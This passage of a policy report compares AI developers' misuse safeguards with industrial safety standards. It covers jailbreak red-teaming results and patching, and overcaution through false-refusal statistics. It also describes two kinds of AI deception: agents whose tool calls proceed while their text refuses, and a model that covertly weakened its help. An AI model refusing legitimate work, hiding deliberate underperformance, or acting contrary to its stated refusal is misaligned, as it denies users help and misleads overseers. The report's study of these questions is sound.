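Anthropic then used a model to search everything human users had written on those platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 were deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This suggests the gap led to little harm, although the search would have missed any misuse the model failed to flag.

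The Next Web reports that Anthropic changed its February rating from very low to low. The company acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms in February and that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In the claim tree by Clymer and colleagues, the error would belong under C3, the claim that the safeguards stay in place. Red-team results do not support that claim.

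The August report also changed the threshold for Anthropic's novel weapons category. The category used to include models that "significantly help" capable attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic does not think its models meet the new definition, though they may give significant help. Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects that a developer would rewrite a threshold if its model crossed it harmlessly, and argues that developers should honour the original anyway. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report and has not done so. In a later outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR asks Anthropic to develop new tests for this category with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

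The system cards that Anthropic publishes with each model continue the safeguard argument more briefly. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than an earlier model, so it applied the protections it already used for Claude Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Critical is the top band of the CJS scale, so this does not rule out a jailbreak one band lower.

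### OpenAI's measured rates

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, labels dangerous abilities High or Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and run code, along with the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). VentureBeat reports that OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, after sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates tried to extract dangerous information. OpenAI then had a classifier check all traffic for biology and a second model, the reasoning monitor, look for weapons content. On OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of the biology content and the monitor caught 84% of the weapons content.

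The ailabwatch post *ChatGPT Agent* also reports that refusal training prevented a bad answer on 88% of one test set and 97% of another. Suppose the monitor reads only what the classifier flags, and the two miss requests independently. Together they would miss about 19%. If refusal training independently missed 12% of the same requests, about 2.3% would get past all three safeguards. If the requests that defeat refusal training are also the ones the other two miss, 12% would get through. The system would reach SIL 1 at 2.3% but not at 12%, and which figure is closer to the truth cannot be determined from the published rates.

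The blog mainly doubts whether users will be unable to jailbreak the system persistently, and it is also sceptical of bans. It notes that outside testers, including AISI and FAR.AI, found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, which leaves readers unsure how hard the next vulnerability is to find. The same problem arises whenever a developer repairs a product after its last test, because only another test of similar effort can show how strong the new version is.

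GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is OpenAI's first model to reach its Critical threshold in cyber. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI guards against misuse with refusal training, classifiers and later detection of abuse, and it treats accounts it considers risky more strictly. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

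Astra therefore fails to refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. But Astra is also more dangerous. If a successful attack with Astra did five times as much damage as one with Sol, and attackers tried equally often, the expected harm would be about the same. OpenAI's claim that Astra is significantly more robust compares two versions of a safeguard, so it doesn't establish whether the new one is good enough for the more dangerous model.

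A refusal rate also measures only part of the system. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol in 1,500 attempts, although Sol fails to refuse two in five requests on OpenAI's list. Sol's classifiers probably stopped many attacks that the model itself would have answered, though OpenAI may also have chosen harder attacks for its list.

### Google DeepMind's template

Google DeepMind set out a general form for safety cases in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. *Safety Cases*, a web summary, describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability safety case, developers use tests of the model's abilities to argue that it cannot cause the harm. In a red-teamed safety case, they accept that it could, but use the results of attacks on the safeguards to argue that the risk is acceptable. The attacks may come from people or automated searches and may target a single safeguard.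 The red team may be given advantages that a sophisticated attacker would have.

Anthropic's February report fits this scheme. It makes an inability case for its weaker models and something close to a red-teamed case for the stronger ones. Opus 4 shows that a developer may have to switch from the first kind of case to the second before a model reaches the capability threshold, once the error range of the capability estimate includes that threshold.

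The template requires only that the safeguards reduce risk to an "adequate" level. The developer chooses the attacker, the amount of red-teaming and the point at which a successful attack counts as failure. Clymer and colleagues go further and use the red team's hours to estimate expected harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework identifies which abilities call for extra protection and determines when the company needs a safety case, but a reviewer would still have to see a completed one to judge a model.

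### Tests by government institutes

Developers have given AISI more access than an ordinary attacker could get. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, models without some guardrails, internal policy guidance and the monitors' written reasoning. It also switched off individual layers so testers could attack the others separately.

Testing each layer alone can reveal faults that the other layers would hide, but it makes the results harder to compare with attacks from outside. Under the Common Criteria, needing secret knowledge of the product can add up to 11 points to a jailbreak's rating, enough to raise it from Enhanced-Basic to High. A tester who finds a jailbreak quickly with inside information has found a real fault, but has not shown that an outsider would find it as quickly.

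The clearest published result concerns GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and also over several exchanges with the model acting as an agent. In May, The Star described a successful attack on OpenAI's newest chatbot, which may be the same one. The safeguard failed by the pass mark in either FAR.AI's or Anthropic's tests.

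Because OpenAI chose the queries, the test could not show whether the company's list was complete. A reviewer might reasonably ask for a test that includes some queries the developer has never seen.

### The documents side by side

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Universal jailbreaks for biological weapons are now much harder to develop or obtain | Contribution to catastrophic risk is very low but not negligible; changed to low in August | Layered safeguards block dangerous biology; Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol | Safeguards reduce misuse risk to an adequate level |
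| Attacker | People with basic scientific training, working for weeks or months | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Users seeking weapons information or forbidden cyber help | A malicious outside user |
| Failure | A highly effective universal jailbreak | The same | A harmful request that a layer misses | A successful red-team attack, with no fixed pass mark |
| Main evidence | 33 or more hours per jailbreak; 98.3% and 99.7% of attacks blocked | No publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025 | 84% and 96% caught in biology; 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks refused | None, as it is a template |
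| Acceptable level | Significant obstacles to the likeliest paths | A sufficiently strong argument | For High models, risk of severe harm sufficiently minimised | Left to the developer |
| Outside testing | Bounty hunters and external partners | Bounty hunters and external red-teamers | AISI, FAR.AI and others | None, as it is a template |
| Withheld | Threat model; details for other companies' clouds | One threat variant, one safeguard and parts of others | Safeguard prototypes and biology guidance that AISI saw | Not applicable |

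### Measured numbers and required practices

The percentages in the table are safeguards' results on particular tests. Unlike the gas valve's 1 in 500, none of them is a limit that a developer has committed to stay within. Anthropic's one day in five to ten comes closest to such a limit, but it is a forecast, which a developer can miss without breaking a commitment. The threshold of 2.8 is a limit, but it determines when a model needs safeguards, not how well they must work.

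Anthropic's argument depends on whether it has met its seven criteria, which are threat modelling, several layers of defence, red-teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, rules for trusted users and coverage of other companies' platforms. IEC 61508 handles systematic failures in a similar way, with a list of required practices rather than a probability. Anthropic's standard doesn't set a pass mark for red-teaming, because a suitable one depends on how well the company can detect and repair jailbreaks.

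IEC's tables grade each measure by safety integrity level, and an international committee maintains them. Anthropic's list has no grades, and the company wrote it, applies it and can change it. IEC 61508 asks a manufacturer who omits a highly recommended measure to justify the omission in writing. Anthropic similarly justified its reduced use of offline monitoring in writing, but in one sentence, and no assessor had to accept the justification.

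The European Union provides a general outside standard in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks signatories for safety mitigations that hold up sufficiently under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model, given how they release the model. It sets no limit on attack success rates. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and that they must keep assessing whether their mitigations work.

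A state-of-the-art requirement becomes stricter as the best developers improve, without anyone rewriting the code. If one company can run a strong classifier cheaply, its competitors will find it harder to defend a weak one. But the requirement gives little indication of how safe the best current safeguards are. AISI found a universal jailbreak in one of the most capable models on the market, so a developer could match the industry's best and still fail red-team testing.

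Required practices also protect only the products the developer applies them to. Anthropic had red-teamed its classifiers, paid bounties and planned rapid repairs while 50,000 contractors used models without those classifiers. A reviewer could have found the gap in the company's own records by asking for a list of every access route to the model and the dates when each safeguard was running on that route.

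## Whether refusal is a safe state

Engineers can design a gas valve to close more often than necessary because a closed valve hurts nobody. A developer who tunes a classifier to block uncertain cases assumes that refusing also leaves people safe.

### Safe states that are not shutdowns

The 1997 draft of IEC 61508's vocabulary defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where the EUC is the equipment under control and safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, similarly defines it as an operating mode that carries no unreasonable level of risk after a failure (quoted in Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*). Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* lists normal operation, degraded operation and a switched-off mode as examples.

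Both definitions depend on the remaining risk, so switching something off is only one way to meet them. If a furnace overheats, cutting the fuel lets it cool, and engineers call a system that can stop safely *fail-safe*. Cutting an aircraft's engines or flight controls in the air would be disastrous, so its critical systems must be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working at full performance despite a fault. Stolte and colleagues place *fail-degraded* systems in between. A car in limp-home mode, for example, can finish the trip at reduced speed.

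The IEC's draft adds that in some situations a safe state exists only while the equipment is under continuous control. It also avoids the concept of "fail safe", which the drafters thought useful for simple equipment with well-defined failures but inappropriate for the full range of systems the standard covers.

Stopping can leave too much risk even when it is the best option available. A faulty automated car may pull over to the side of the road, reaching what vehicle engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Stolte and colleagues point out that the remaining risk may still exceed the accepted threshold, for instance because other drivers have to avoid the stationary car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) keeps this distinction between minimal and acceptable risk for cars that people drive remotely. Engineers therefore have to consider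 neighbouring systems when judging whether a state is safe. For an AI assistant, these include the user and whatever the user is working on.

### A furnace for some users and an aircraft for others

In cars, too, the same reaction to a failure can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Schmid, Fritzsch and Hellhake (2021) explain in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* that a partly automated driving system may switch off after a failure because the driver is supervising and can take over. A highly automated system has no such backup and must keep operating until it reaches a safe state.

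An assistant's refusal is safe if the user has another source of help. A student who can't get an answer about viruses can open a textbook, but a nurse on a night shift with an urgent question about an overdose may have nobody else to ask in time. For the nurse, a refusal is closer to shutting down an aircraft's engines in flight than to switching off a furnace. The developer usually can't tell from the text of a question which kind of user is asking.

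Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied this problem with commands to industrial machines. Setting a machine to 100 revolutions per minute is acceptable if the light beam that guards it is clear, and dangerous if someone is interrupting the beam. The text of the request is the same in both cases, so a program that receives only the text, and always gives the same answer to the same text, must get one of them wrong.

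The researchers tested four language models on 15 such pairs. One model denied every command when it saw only the text. It was right on 33 of 50 commands, because 33 were unsafe, but it got no pair entirely right. Once the researchers supplied the rules and the state of the machine, it got 13 pairs right. Another model still got none, so the added information does not guarantee a correct decision. The test is small and involved no real machine, but it shows how a model that always refuses can look fairly safe when many of the requests are dangerous.

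Conversations about suicide are a clearer case in which stopping is the wrong response. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention self-harm to a language model are typically expressing distress, not asking for help to hurt themselves. Suicide prevention relies on sustained contact and planning for safety with the person, so a safeguard that ends the conversation may increase the risk. A model should therefore refuse to supply a method but continue the conversation.

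*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military benchmark, reports refusal rates of at most 1.7%, or nine questions. Refusals tended to concentrate on high-consequence subjects, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees. The paper concludes that refusal on these subjects "is not benign", but it infers the harm from the subject matter because it tested questions, not operations. Still, an average refusal rate can hide a concentration of refusals where users most need an answer.

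### What a refusal achieves

A model that refuses a request adds nothing to any harm that follows from it. Refusal is also simple, and a safeguard can refuse at any point, whatever the subject. A hospital's safety system may need hours of emergency power to keep patients safe, but a classifier only has to withhold a message. When the possible harm is a biological weapon, a developer can reasonably accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one serious leak.

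Refusal is no longer a simple safe state when the model can act. An AI agent that uses tools, for instance to run commands or change files, can write that it refuses while its tool call goes ahead. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested for this with 2,304 prompts and found that, in some cases, the gap between refusals in text and behaviour with tools reached 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. This is like a control panel that shows a valve as closed while gas still flows. A developer who wants to claim refusal as the safe state of an agent has to check the agent's actions rather than its text.

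### What happens after a refusal

A refusal leaves the attacker free to act. Some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected from engineers require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until someone takes an additional step, such as an external reset. A refusal doesn't meet this requirement, because the model accepts the next message immediately and the attacker can rephrase the request or take it to another model. An account ban comes closer, but only until the attacker opens a new account.

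The definition in IEC 61508 therefore gives two different results for one refusal. The refused request poses no further risk, but the risk from the attacker's campaign may have hardly changed. This is another reason to state the main claim per campaign.

Stopping an agent partway through a task also has consequences. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It has taken the old one offline when a classifier mistakes its next command for an attack and ends the session. The company now has no working system, whereas a refusal at the start would have kept the old database running. The IEC recognises in its draft that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. For the agent, these could be points at which it has either completed a step or undone it, and the developer could have a block trigger a return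 to the last such point. The return must then work under the same restrictions that stopped the task.

Researchers who test coding agents have begun to withhold credit for needless refusals. *SABER* (2026), which tested 13 models, does not count a blanket refusal as safe if the agent had a clear safe way to complete the task. This rule affected 233 of 9,308 runs, or 2.5%. In all, 12.5% of runs avoided harm only because the agent abandoned the task or refused it unnecessarily. Counting the 233 refusals as safe would have barely changed the ranking of the models, so the rule matters more for what a developer can claim about one model than for comparisons between models.

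Attackers can also learn from refusals. Stolte and colleagues point out that when a system that normally produces continuous output suddenly goes silent, the silence reveals information. When a classifier blocks a message, the attacker learns that something in the message triggered it. If a model discusses nine research topics freely and refuses the tenth, the refusal suggests to an attacker that the tenth is worth investigating.

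Amer and colleagues, who proved the limits on perfect guards, argue that a restriction may withhold a warning or remedy that people need, or information that would reveal a defect in the policy itself. They ask anyone proposing a restriction to assess the harm from withholding content as well as the harm from the content it lets through.

### False refusals as spurious trips

IEC 61508 classes the unnecessary closing of a valve as a *safe failure*. According to the definitions that Schneider Electric reproduces, a safe failure makes a safety function operate when it should not and puts the equipment into a safe state. Engineers also calculate the *safe failure fraction*, the rate of safe failures divided by the rate of all failures, and for hardware a high fraction is a good sign.

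The safe failure fraction would be a perverse measure for a classifier. Suppose a classifier handles a million requests, misses one harmful request and blocks 1,000 legitimate ones. Its safe failure fraction is 1,000 out of 1,001, or 99.9%. If the developer improves the classifier so that it blocks only 100 legitimate requests, the fraction falls to 99%. Using this measure means assuming that every false refusal is harmless, which is the point in dispute.

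Whether a false refusal counts as harm depends on the standard's definition. In the IEC's draft, harm means physical injury or damage to health, including injury that results indirectly from damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a security consultant who loses an afternoon to a false refusal has lost production, like a factory after a spurious trip, but has not been harmed. If the consultant was trying to restore a hospital's computers, however, patients may be harmed. The definition also excludes purely financial losses from a cyberattack, so a developer who wants to count those as harm should also count the losses from false refusals.

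### A hundred legitimate requests for each harmful one

If harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks it along with 0.1% of legitimate requests. It then blocks about 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The same assumption gives these figures for the classifiers that Anthropic researchers described in 2025 and 2026. They are calculated as if all refused traffic were legitimate, which is nearly true when harmful requests are this rare.

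| Classifier system | Ordinary traffic refused | Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype from the first bounty programme (2025) | 44% | About 44,000 |
| More practical version (2025) | 0.38 percentage points above the model without classifiers | About 380 |
| Last generation in the later comparison (2026) | 0.073% | About 70 |
| Production grade (2026) | 0.050% | About 50 |

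These ratios depend on the share of requests that are harmful, which nobody has measured well. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, each ratio would be about ten times lower. The production-grade system refuses one request in 2,000, so if it catches nearly everything harmful in its field, the harmful share there can't be much higher than one in 2,000.

Blocking can be worthwhile even if it causes 100 false refusals for every harmful request it blocks. If a false refusal costs its user $5 on average, those 100 cost $500, so blocking is worthwhile if it prevents more than $500 of expected harm per harmful request. Repeated attempts by attackers and serious damage from false refusals both raise that figure. If nine attackers in ten eventually get their answer anyway, each harmful request would have to threaten more than $5,000 of harm. If one false refusal in 10,000 also leads to $1 million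 of damage, because a clinician or defender did not get help in time, the average cost of a false refusal rises from $5 to $105. The 100 false refusals then cost $10,500, before accounting for attackers who try again. These amounts are invented, but a developer who sets a classifier's threshold implicitly chooses an exchange rate between false refusals and prevented harm.

Fable 5's biology classifier shows how unevenly refusals can affect users. Most sessions at launch triggered no classifier, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's decision to launch with almost all biology queries blocked. In a small test by an individual, seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions (36%). It blocked all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. A biology teacher would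 have found the product nearly useless, though the choice of subjects makes 36% meaningless as a rate for ordinary traffic.

Anthropic defended the launch by saying that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier, so that far more health and teaching questions get through. The company has also reported that Fable 5.1's newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of that reduction to a rule change that lets users look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from counting more requests as legitimate, not from a more accurate classifier.

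### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to replace the choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intention. In the paper's example, OpenAI's older model o3, trained to refuse, fully answered a neutrally worded question about the electrical equipment for lighting fireworks from a distance, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information.

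The newer method teaches three responses: a full answer, a *safe completion* that stays at a general level, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During training, each answer gets a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

If the reward is helpfulness (*h*) multiplied by safety (*s*), a fully dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it does not help. Multiplying the scores enforces safety less strictly than a hard limit would. With invented scores, a safe answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, while a slightly unsafe one with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7 earns 0.63. Whether training rewards slightly unsafe answers therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls near the limit of what is allowed.

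In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared the methods by training two otherwise identical models. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in much more than their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity.

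| Comparison | Trained to refuse | Trained for safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that human reviewers rated safe, controlled experiment | 87% | 90% |
| Reviewers found the answer more helpful, controlled experiment | 30% | 53% |
| Answers that human reviewers rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Reviewers found the answer more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |
| Unsafe biology answers with moderate or high potential for harm, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 42.7% | 14.7% |

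The last row matters most for a safety claim, because it suggests that the remaining failures are milder. The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive, because the automatic graders' scale gives a hard refusal the lowest mark by definition, so almost any polite alternative scores higher. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so it is unclear how well the method works against someone who spends weeks collecting partial answers.

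A safe completion corresponds to the degraded operating mode in ISO 26262. It can be a better safe state than refusal for the clinician or researcher, who gets some help. It is as safe as refusal against an attacker if the general answer adds nothing dangerous, which the developer has to show for each subject. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

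### A weaker model, with notice

Anthropic uses a different kind of degraded operation for Fable 5. It sends blocked requests to a weaker model and notifies the user. By August, Claude Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the seconds0 test, so a user whose biology question was blocked by Fable 5 would still have received an answer. With this fallback, a user who is wrongly refused loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers.

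Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because dual-use requests still go to a weaker model. Its examples show why legitimate work is hard to distinguish from misuse. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

The fallback is a safe state only if the weaker model, with its own safeguards, poses an acceptable risk. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. But replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback changed the state the safety function puts the system in, just as raising the top speed of a car's limp-home mode would. A developer who upgrades the fallback model has to assess it again, even if the classifier stays the same.

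### Verified access

A user's identity and purpose are missing from the text of a request, like the machine's state in the test by Taukoor and colleagues. Verifying users supplies some of this information. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards, and Fable 5.1 also has a biology access programme.

Verification reduces spurious trips, but it does not create a safe state, because it determines who faces the safeguard and not what happens when the safeguard acts. If 90 of the 100 legitimate users blocked for each harmful request could prove their profession, ten would still be blocked. But the developer would depend more on the vetting and on the security of the verified users' accounts. Verification also takes time, so it does not help a doctor who needs an answer tonight and has not enrolled.

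### Covert reduction of capability

At its release on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. If the safeguard detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as infrastructure for training large models, the model still responded, but the system deliberately weakened its help. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

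Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote of "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. By the next day Anthropic had promised to make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

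A technical argument for concealment is that an attacker who gets no refusals can't use them to find the classifier's limits. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards can be narrower and so produce very few false positives. A visible safeguard is easier to get past and has to be broader.

Judged against the definition, however, covert reduction is the worst alternative. Stolte and colleagues note that when a system runs below its normal performance, the systems around it may have to adapt, and that a car's stability control usually alerts the driver when it has shut down. A user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor can't look for a better one. An engineer might build on faulty advice that a refusal would have kept out of the project, so the safeguard can create a new hazard. Users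 also can't report false positives they can't see, so the claim of very few false positives is hard for outsiders to check.

It is also doubtful that this was a safety function as the standards define it. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid accelerating the companies most willing to break its terms, and faster AI development at a competitor could cause physical harm only through several further steps. When it made the safeguard visible, Anthropic warned users to expect more false positives while it tuned the classifiers.

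## Patching classifiers and the rules for modification and revalidation

Tuning a classifier after release changes a safety function while people depend on it. Plant engineers are wary of such changes because some accidents begin with one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of them, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, second only to inadequate specification at 44%. The 20% represents only about seven incidents, and HSE carried the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition of *Out of control* into the 2003 edition, though it considered the lessons still valid.

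### What IEC 61508 asks of a change

Suppose a plant wants the software behind its gas valve to trip at 9.5 bar instead of 9. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a template that assessors use to check software against IEC 61508. It implies these steps:

1. Someone submits a request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. Nobody starts work until an authorised person has approved it.
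2. Engineers carry out an *impact analysis*, which identifies the parts of the software and the documents that the change touches.
3. If the change affects safety, the work goes back to the right phase of development. A new trip pressure alters the requirements, so the engineers return to the requirements. A coding slip takes them back only to the code.
4. A plan names competent people, specifies the change and sets the scope of the tests, which depends on the safety integrity level.
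5. The engineers re-verify the changed modules and any others the change affects. They also run *regression tests*, which check that whatever worked before still works, and revalidate the complete system.
6. They record the request, the analysis, the new version and the test results.

The manufacturer must also keep master copies of released software for as long as the software is in operation, and must be able to rebuild earlier versions. According to IEC (2026), the third edition adds requirements on regression testing. IEC's 2025 draft of that edition keeps the clause on modification.

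Impact analysis works best on software made of separate modules with few connections, because an engineer can then trace what a change will affect. Retraining a neural classifier can shift all of its weights at once, which may change how it classifies requests unrelated to the reported jailbreak. Tracing would show only that the change affects the whole classifier, which does not help an engineer choose tests. Developers therefore have to rely almost entirely on regression tests and revalidation.

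The rules also require engineers to qualify each new version of a tool that helps produce the software. According to the template, nobody can assume that a new version of a complex tool, such as a compiler, is free of new faults. The language model that writes a classifier's training examples is a tool of this kind, so replacing it counts as a change even if the written policy stays the same.

Even conventional engineers find the procedure slow. In *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*, Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues complain that companies do the whole analysis before any work starts, which is costly and delays the change. They propose a short analysis at the start and a second one during development. For a simple change, a developer would do the analysis and record why the change counts as simple. No company had yet applied the proposal. Stålhane and colleagues also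 cite research that found many software engineers analyse impact by intuition and fail to predict all of it, which is a reason to be cautious about letting developers decide which changes are simple.

### Rapid response

AI developers would like to be able to change their safeguards within days or hours. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of building a defence around speed. It observed that even the best defences had been publicly broken within hours of release, and proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples.

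To test this, the researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a classifier that reads incoming requests. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then wrote 1,000 attempted variants of each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, a step the researchers call *proliferation*. They retrained the classifier on these variants together with ordinary requests, then attacked the system again, once with the same strategies and once with altered forms the defender had never seen.

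After one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% on average, and that of the altered forms by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from proliferation. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% after retraining without proliferation, and about 1.3% with all 1,000 proliferation attempts. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, because the researchers had adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep them steady.

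The 93.6% is the more relevant figure because attackers adapt. If an altered jailbreak worked half the time before the patch, it would work 3.2% of the time afterwards. An attacker who tried 30 variations, each with an independent chance of working, would still have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

The experiment also covered only one round of patching, and the researchers assumed that a later review would recognise every harmful answer. Peng and colleagues warn that the approach needs timely detection and may not be enough where a single answer can do great harm. Attackers who know how the patches work might design attacks that evade them.

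Later results from real products are weaker than the benchmark results. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 cut misses on earlier bounty attacks only fourfold, although the previous classifiers had left much less room for improvement, and the company has fixed reported jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped. Google doubts that jailbreaks can be fixed quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and disagree, citing methods that block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions are defensible, because a developer can quickly block a known class without making its system much harder to attack in new ways.

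### The cost of leaving a jailbreak open

An unpatched universal jailbreak is a dangerous failure that lasts until someone repairs it. Engineers call the share of time in which a safety function cannot act its *unavailability*. If attackers find *n* universal jailbreaks a year and each stays open for *d* days, the unavailability is roughly

*n* × *d* / 365.

If six jailbreaks a year each stay open for 10 days, the safeguard is defeated about 16% of the time, which is within Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten. The table shows how this share changes with the time taken to close each jailbreak.

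| Time each of six jailbreaks stays open | Share of the year defeated | Equivalent band |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the limit that Clymer and colleagues set their developer | 49% | Worse than SIL 1 |
| 10 days | 16% | Worse than SIL 1 |
| 6 days | 9.9% | Barely SIL 1 |
| 1 day | 1.6% | SIL 1 |
| 12 hours | 0.8% | SIL 2 |

The formula counts a day twice if two jailbreaks are open at once. If discoveries come at random times, the correct figure is about 39% for 30 days and 15% for 10 days. The bottom rows hardly change.

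A strict reading of the modification rules would undermine the safety function they are meant to preserve. Suppose a full revalidation, including a new bounty exercise, takes six weeks, and the old classifier stays in service in the meantime. By the same arithmetic, six jailbreaks a year would leave the safeguard defeated about half the time, after allowing for overlaps.

Comparing these figures with the SIL bands requires treating one attacker arriving on a random day as one demand, although a classifier formally belongs on the hourly scale. The sum also relies on three assumptions that real attackers are likely to violate.

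One assumption is that discoveries arrive steadily and the safeguard is intact at the start of the year. FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks at once in each of the two weakest models it tested. A safeguard with that many jailbreaks is defeated from the first day, and patching six a year would not restore it.

The developer must also detect every jailbreak, and unavailability counts from the moment an attacker finds it. If the only detection is a monthly red-team exercise that catches every jailbreak, each one stays hidden for 15 days on average. Patching it in one more day gives an unavailability of 26%, and patching it in an hour gives 25%, so faster patching barely helps when detection is this slow. If one of the six jailbreaks escapes detection, it stays open for half of the first year on average, and for all of the second unless a later change closes it.

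Finally, the calculation assumes that every attacker knows about each jailbreak. If only one in ten hears of each jailbreak before the patch, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker can use one on a random day is 1.6%, even when each stays open for 10 days. Keeping jailbreaks secret until they are fixed therefore lowers the risk about as much as patching ten times faster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the norm in software security, where researchers kept a flaw private for a few months while the company repaired it.

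Fast patching does little to keep out attackers who wait. With six jailbreaks a year, someone who watches for 100 days has an 84% chance of finding at least one open if each lasts 10 days, and an 81% chance if each lasts one day. Faster patching does cut the expected access from about 16 days to less than two, which is a great improvement if the attack needs months of advice.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for any real product, because developers don't publish how many jailbreaks they receive or how long each stays open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish both for each model. They write that AI companies set their own timelines for updates and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply.

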